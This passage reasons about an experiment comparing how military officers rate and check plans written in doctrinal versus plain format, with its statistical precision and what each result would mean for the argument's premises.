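If $E_F$ is zero or negative, the third premise is false for these plans and readers. MIT News reported a negative result of this kind for contracts, where lawyers preferred the writer of the simplified version. A result near zero is evidence against the premise only if it is precise. With 91 officers in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of 0.35 points either way, which would make a half-point effect unlikely but could not rule out an effect of 0.2 points.

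Officers might rate doctrinal plans higher but approve the same plans and find the same errors as readers of the plain version. The third premise would then be true of ratings, but the higher ratings would not have affected which plans went forward. If informed officers rated the doctrinal version no higher than did the planners who had checked it, the fourth premise would be false.

Finding that officers catch more errors in the doctrinal version would damage the argument most. Perhaps the familiar layout leaves them more attention for the arithmetic. A staff worried about hidden errors would then have good reason to require machines to use the standard format.
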